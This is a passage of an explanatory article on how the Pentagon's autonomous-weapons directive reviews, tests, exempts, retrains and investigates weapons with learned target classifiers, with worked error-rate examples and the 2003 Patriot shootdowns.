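| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

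For a learned seeker, checking the risk to non-targets would be more useful before fielding than before development, when the final network doesn't exist yet and nobody can know how often it will mistake a bus for a truck. The officials can still raise the question later, since the testing has to match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. But they only have to verify that the tests assessed reliability, and the directive sets no minimum level of reliability.

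The first review can still be very useful if officials use it to examine the requirements. They could ask for the classifier's permitted error rate, the operating conditions and the plan for collecting data, which are all easy to change at that stage. Officials have a reason to refuse approval if the program's managers promise "high accuracy" but cannot say how many independent encounters they will test.

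A working group prepares the cases. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the Joint Staff, and the Pentagon's legal, AI and operational test offices, so some can interpret test reports. All must be government employees or serving military personnel, which excludes outside experts. The directive does not require the officials to publish their decisions or the reasons for them.

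### Exemptions and the waiver

These officials do not review most homing missiles, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. That category includes missiles that lock on after launch, if crews follow the required procedures. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they engage only equipment and an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A further exemption covers weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment.

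The hypothetical interceptor battery would be exempt under the rule for base defense. The exemptions depend on what the weapon is for and what the operator does, so the battery's software might be harder to verify than that of an attack drone that goes through both reviews. If a manufacturer put the same recognition network into an anti-ship missile and a drone that hunts for ships by itself, only the drone would need senior approval.

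There is a reasonable case for the defensive exemption, because automatic defenses have been in service for decades, their crews supervise them, and people may die if an attack gets through. The case is weaker for a learned classifier, which has no such record, and supervision is a limited safeguard when the crew has only seconds to act.

Pentagon guidance is supposed to require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Programs can ask the working group for advice. Commanders must get the approval that was waived before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover. For example, a commander would need a senior review to take the interceptors off a base and program them to hunt vehicles along a road. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary purchasing approvals, hazard analysis and testing.

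In an urgent military need, any of the four senior officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them, so an official can request a waiver of their own review. The directive does not define "urgent" or set a time limit on a waiver. The waiver covers only the senior review, and the separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. A drone fielded urgently under a waiver should still have test results and a lawyer's opinion, although the senior officials would not have examined them.

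### What a weapons lawyer needs from the tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

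Pentagon lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the type of weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. Learned software rarely affects the first two questions but matters for the third, because a weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military target. The lawyers consider the weapon's normal, expected use and do not have to foresee every way a commander could misuse it.

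A single accuracy figure does little to answer that question. Suppose a drone's network recognizes 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. On a highway with 5 military trucks and 500 civilian ones, it will on average mark 4.75 military trucks and 5 civilian ones as targets, so more than half its targets would be unlawful. In a depot near the front with 40 military trucks and 2 civilian ones, it will on average mark 38 military trucks and 0.02 civilian ones. The lawyer could approve the drone for the depot and not for the highway, but only if the test report gives the two error rates separately and someone has estimated how many military and civilian trucks are in each place.

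The lawyer also needs to know how many independent encounters each rate is based on, what the weather was, and which version of the network the testers used. The objects missing from the tests may matter most. If the tests included no ambulances, the lawyer cannot judge how the network would treat one. Soldiers who surrender are also protected, and tests on only intact armored vehicles provide no evidence of how the network would treat a crew climbing out with their hands up. If the tests leave out a situation like this, the lawyer can ask for more tests or make approval conditional on using the weapon where that situation is unlikely.

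These gaps are much easier to fill early. Article 36 applies from the "study" of a weapon onward, so a lawyer can ask engineers to include ambulances when they write the data requirements. If the lawyer can only point out at the end of the program that ambulances are missing from the data, the manufacturer may already have built the missiles.

Even a good legal review leaves important decisions to commanders. Whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians depends on the value of the target and who is nearby at the time, so no test can settle it in advance. Each state reviews its own weapons, the protocol does not require it to publish the result, and no international body checks the review.

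### Whether the overseers have enough people

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon must also check that it complies with the Pentagon's Responsible AI pathway, a 2022 plan that lists 64 lines of effort for putting the department's ethical principles into practice. As of April 2026, 29 of them were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

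The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026. The report counts 378 reported military uses of AI as of February and examines ten of them, including automatic target recognition. GAO asked ten Pentagon offices about one project each. Seven expected their project to be monitored continuously, and the other three did not know whether it would be. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that six of the ten offices had identified operational risks. Four offices also said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI.

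The four offices that found no risks are probably more worrying than the six that did, since any system that identifies targets carries some risk. But they may have found none because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. The auditors carried out the survey between June and August 2025 and warned that ten selected cases cannot show how common the problems are. The results are good evidence that oversight is uneven, but they don't show that a third of Pentagon AI projects will go unmonitored.

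Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo and were not formal instructions, KJZZ reported. Directive 3000.09, however, requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and the pathway, so a missile program has less freedom to treat them as advice than an office buying AI for paperwork.

The division responsible for the tenets had filled 3 of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, and officials told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. A council where different parts of the department discuss problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said more collaboration could have helped with difficulties they had in that period. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council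 and deal with the staffing problem, but it had not carried them out by October 22.

The reorganization also affects independence. Since August 2025, the Pentagon's AI office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The same under secretary oversees research priorities, is responsible for minimum thresholds of risk, and decides whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. Giving one official all these tasks makes them easier to coordinate but leaves fewer people with the standing to disagree.

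Congress set up the operational test office, DOT&E, to be independent of the people who develop and buy weapons, so its capacity is especially important. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work, and he expected it to save more than $300 million a year. The proposed budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported in 2026 would reduce the office's resources further.

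Directive 3000.09 requires this office to approve operational test plans for the largest programs, evaluate whether their testing was rigorous enough, set standards for collecting data in service, and direct what happens when software changes. The military services do most of the testing, so it will continue despite the cuts. But the office will have fewer people to notice problems such as a service's 299 encounters coming from 13 flights, and those people will have more to check as learned components change every few months.

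### Delay as a risk

Hegseth argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. In a January 2026 speech, he said that for military AI the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He applied this argument to approvals in a memorandum on counter-drone systems, signed on September 28. A spokesperson for the task force that coordinates these systems said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

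*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon announcement published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes the main changes. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Once a system has passed through a weapons safety review for a particular configuration and use case, the military services may review it again only if a "material change" has added a new risk. Officials should give interim or conditional approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. The memorandum does not change the rules for operating these systems or authorize anyone to compromise safety.

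Much of this is sensible. If the Army has already checked that a launcher will not fire by accident in storage, the Air Force gains little by checking the same launcher again. Ten days is also enough for a lawyer to read a well-organized file, and the ten days start only when the file is complete. That is too little time to commission new tests, so the quality of the review depends on what the program has already put in the file.

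The ban on repeated reviews works less well for learned software. An interceptor with a retrained network may look identical to the old one and have the same part number, and often only testing can show whether the retraining created a new risk. The announcement does not stop a cautious safety office from treating every new set of weights as a new configuration.

The use case is also harder to define. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that officials must use existing documentation, including test results, when another part of the government has already cleared a system. In the interceptor example, 299 encounters without a mistake were enough at a quiet base, but moving the system beside a busy airport made the classifier's limit ten times stricter and raised the required number to 2,995. An official at the airport should reuse the 299 encounters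 and ask for the rest. If "defending a base against drones" counts as one use case, the official may have no grounds to ask for more encounters.

The memorandum also makes it more trouble to refuse than to approve. A refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a corrected version dated November 5, told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Components must also send their completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Written reasons for refusal are useful because developers can see what to fix. Requiring written reasons for approval too would be just as useful to accident investigators and would remove the incentive to approve doubtful cases.

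The Pentagon is right that delay can cost lives, and it is possible to compare the two risks. Suppose a base without interceptors suffers one drone attack a month, each killing two people on average, and the interceptors would prevent 80 percent of these deaths. A six-month delay then costs

6 × 2 × 0.8 = 9.6 lives

Now suppose the crew would launch 60 interceptors in those six months, with an airliner carrying 150 people in view in 1 percent of launches and no independent safeguard. If the classifier mistakes airliners for drones at a rate e, the expected number of deaths is

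60 × 0.01 × e × 150 = 90e

At an error rate of 5 percent this comes to 4.5 deaths, so fielding the interceptors at once would save lives overall. At 20 percent it comes to 18, so waiting would be better. The two risks are equal at about 10.7 percent. Whether delay is justified therefore depends on the error rate, which only testing can establish, but not much testing is needed. By the zero-failure rule, 27 independent encounters without a mistake would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 10.7 percent.

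This supports interim approval after a short test, followed by more encounters while the weapon is in use, but not approval without a test. The comparison also counts soldiers and airline passengers equally, and a government could reasonably decide that it must protect the passengers more strictly.

Critics of the Pentagon's approach mostly deny that safety work slows AI adoption. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing and training show operators what a system can and cannot do. GAO argued that filling the vacant posts would help the department adopt AI faster. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September that officials appeared to be putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

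Daniels's point is strongest for errors that make a weapon useless as well as dangerous, such as a seeker locking on to haze. It is weaker where effectiveness and safety conflict and somebody has to choose between them. For example, a crew that lowers its threshold to catch more drones will also mark more harmless aircraft.

Outside pressure may help reduce the danger to aircraft. In November 2026, five federal departments agreed to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a role in assessing the safety of counter-drone systems, according to Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*. The FAA knows how often crewed aircraft pass a base, a figure the interceptor's engineers need. It can recommend changes and restrict the airspace, but its powers in the published description do not include a veto over a weapon.

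### Retraining an approved weapon

A learned seeker may need to change soon after officials approve it, because the enemy repaints its vehicles or a crew discovers an error. The directive encourages quick changes, and before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Testers must work just as fast, because retraining can introduce new errors.

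Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. For a network, testers can replay recorded encounters through the old and new versions and compare the results one by one. Say that the interceptor's old classifier makes 60 mistakes in 10,000 recorded encounters and the retrained one makes 50. The total has improved, but the new version has corrected 45 of the old mistakes and made 35 new ones:

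60 − 45 + 35 = 50

Suppose medical helicopters appear in 400 of the encounters and account for 30 of the new mistakes. The old version misidentified two of these helicopters, and the new version misidentifies the same two, for a total of 32. Testers who compared only the totals for all encounters would have approved the update, even though the error rate for medical helicopters rose from 0.5 percent to 8 percent.

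A replay of 10,000 encounters might take a night, but it can only find errors in recorded scenes. If the update is meant to deal with smoke, the testers need new encounters in smoke. At a base where ten crewed aircraft pass each day, collecting 299 encounters takes a month, even if all are different enough to count as independent. A program can shorten the wait by recording new scenes continuously, before an update needs them.

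The directive requires testing after changes, but some of its detailed requirements suit hand-written software better than trained models. Testers must look for new "operating states", such as searching, tracking or attacking, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may lead to a new operational test of the whole system. Retraining usually leaves the states and the order between them unchanged, but it may change what the weapon attacks. The more general requirement that any change get appropriate testing still applies, with DOT&E directing how much testing to do.

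A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a change of algorithm, because it changes the network's weights, which determine its behavior, but not its layers or arithmetic. An approval for "hostile drones" would cover a newly added type of drone, but an approval for nine named types would not. Programs therefore have an incentive to ask for broad approvals, and officials who grant them should insist on test results for every type covered.

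One possible solution comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan describing which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must reach. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Weapon officials could similarly approve the addition of new drone types in advance, for example, as long as the error rate for every kind of crewed aircraft stays below 1 percent on data that the developers have never seen. Any other change would go back for review. This would be less reliable for weapons than for medical devices, because developers cannot anticipate what an enemy will do.

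### Noticing drift and going back

Before fielding, officials must also verify that someone is watching for changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data and use. Changes in use are easy to overlook. For example, monitoring only the images might not reveal that commanders had moved the interceptors beside a busy airport.

A change in the data can have more than one cause. If the classifier has marked 2 percent of passing objects as hostile for months and the share rises to 6 percent, the enemy may be sending more drones, or the classifier may be misreading aircraft in autumn fog. The crew can tell which only by finding out what some of the objects were, for instance from air-traffic records.

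If a new version performs badly, the quickest remedy is often to reinstall the previous one. This requires the program to have kept the old weights with their matching software, settings and calibration. The program must also track which version each missile contains, since updating a stock of 600 missiles in sealed containers may take months, during which the stock will hold a mix of versions. A crew that has trained with one version could fire another without realizing it.

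Going back to the old version may also be unsafe. If the program retrained the classifier because the old one could not recognize a new attack drone, going back restores the lower error rate for medical helicopters but leaves the system unable to recognize the new drone. The commander decides which version to use and needs the error rates for both. In some cases it will be better to restrict how the system is used, for example by keeping the new classifier but requiring the crew to confirm every helicopter-sized object.

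### What investigators learned from the Patriot shootdowns

When a weapon hits the wrong target, investigators have to work out why. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show what they can do if the software follows written rules. One US battery shot down a British Tornado on March 23, and another US unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. The software compared an object's flight with criteria that its developers had written to cover such missiles worldwide, and the board concluded that these criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery had queried the aircraft's identification equipment and received no answer, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The crew had little outside information because their main communications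 equipment had not arrived, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused more on recognizing threats than on false alarms.

In the second case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew was told to make its launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the battery fired. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

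Because the classification criteria were written rules, investigators could compare them with the Tornado's flight and explain why the software classified the aircraft as it did. They could also recommend a specific correction, and engineers could predict from the code what else it would affect. This analysis came too late to help the crews. Ten days after the first shootdown, other operators of the same kind of system made a similar mistake, and the board's summary appeared more than a year later.

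A Patriot battery would today probably count as an operator-supervised defense against sudden attacks, which the directive exempts from senior review. The best-documented wrong engagements by an automated weapon, the Patriot shootdowns, therefore come from an exempt category, although the review might not have prevented them.

### Records for a learned system

If a learned classifier had made the same mistakes, investigators would have found no criteria to read. They would have to reconstruct the error by experiment, and for that they would need:

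- the exact weights and software in the weapon that fired, and the processor it ran on
- the sensor data that the network received in the seconds before its decision
- the scores it produced, the threshold in force, and any warnings from monitors
- what the crew saw on their screens, what they did, and when
- the training data, test results and approvals for that version, including any risk that an official accepted

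Engineers with the weights and the sensor data could rerun the network and confirm that it makes the same error. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the haze or the aircraft's angle, until the output changes. This can establish what the network responded to, although it takes longer than reading a rule and may leave several possible explanations. The training records would show whether the developers had included such a scene, and the approval records would show whether somebody had known about the weakness and accepted it.

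Whether these records survive depends on where the network runs. Patriot classified its targets in a computer on the ground, which remained after the launch. A battery with a learned classifier on the ground could likewise store all its records up to the moment of firing. If a seeker chooses its target in flight, the warhead's explosion destroys any records that have not been transmitted. Officials could make transmission a condition of approval by requiring a transmitter on test missiles and on a share of the operational stock. Where a transmitter would be impractical, investigators could still test an identical missile from the same batch on images of the strike location, taken in similar conditions.

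Failures during trials are easier to investigate because the hardware often survives, but responsibility can still be unclear. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California the previous month, an uncrewed boat stalled and another struck it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier incident, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A source told Reuters that software failures and human error had caused both incidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The public accounts do not establish whether a learned component was at fault. When one company builds the vehicle and another supplies the software that steers it, each may have only part of the record, so the contract should require both to log the commands that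 pass between the vehicle and the software, using synchronized clocks.
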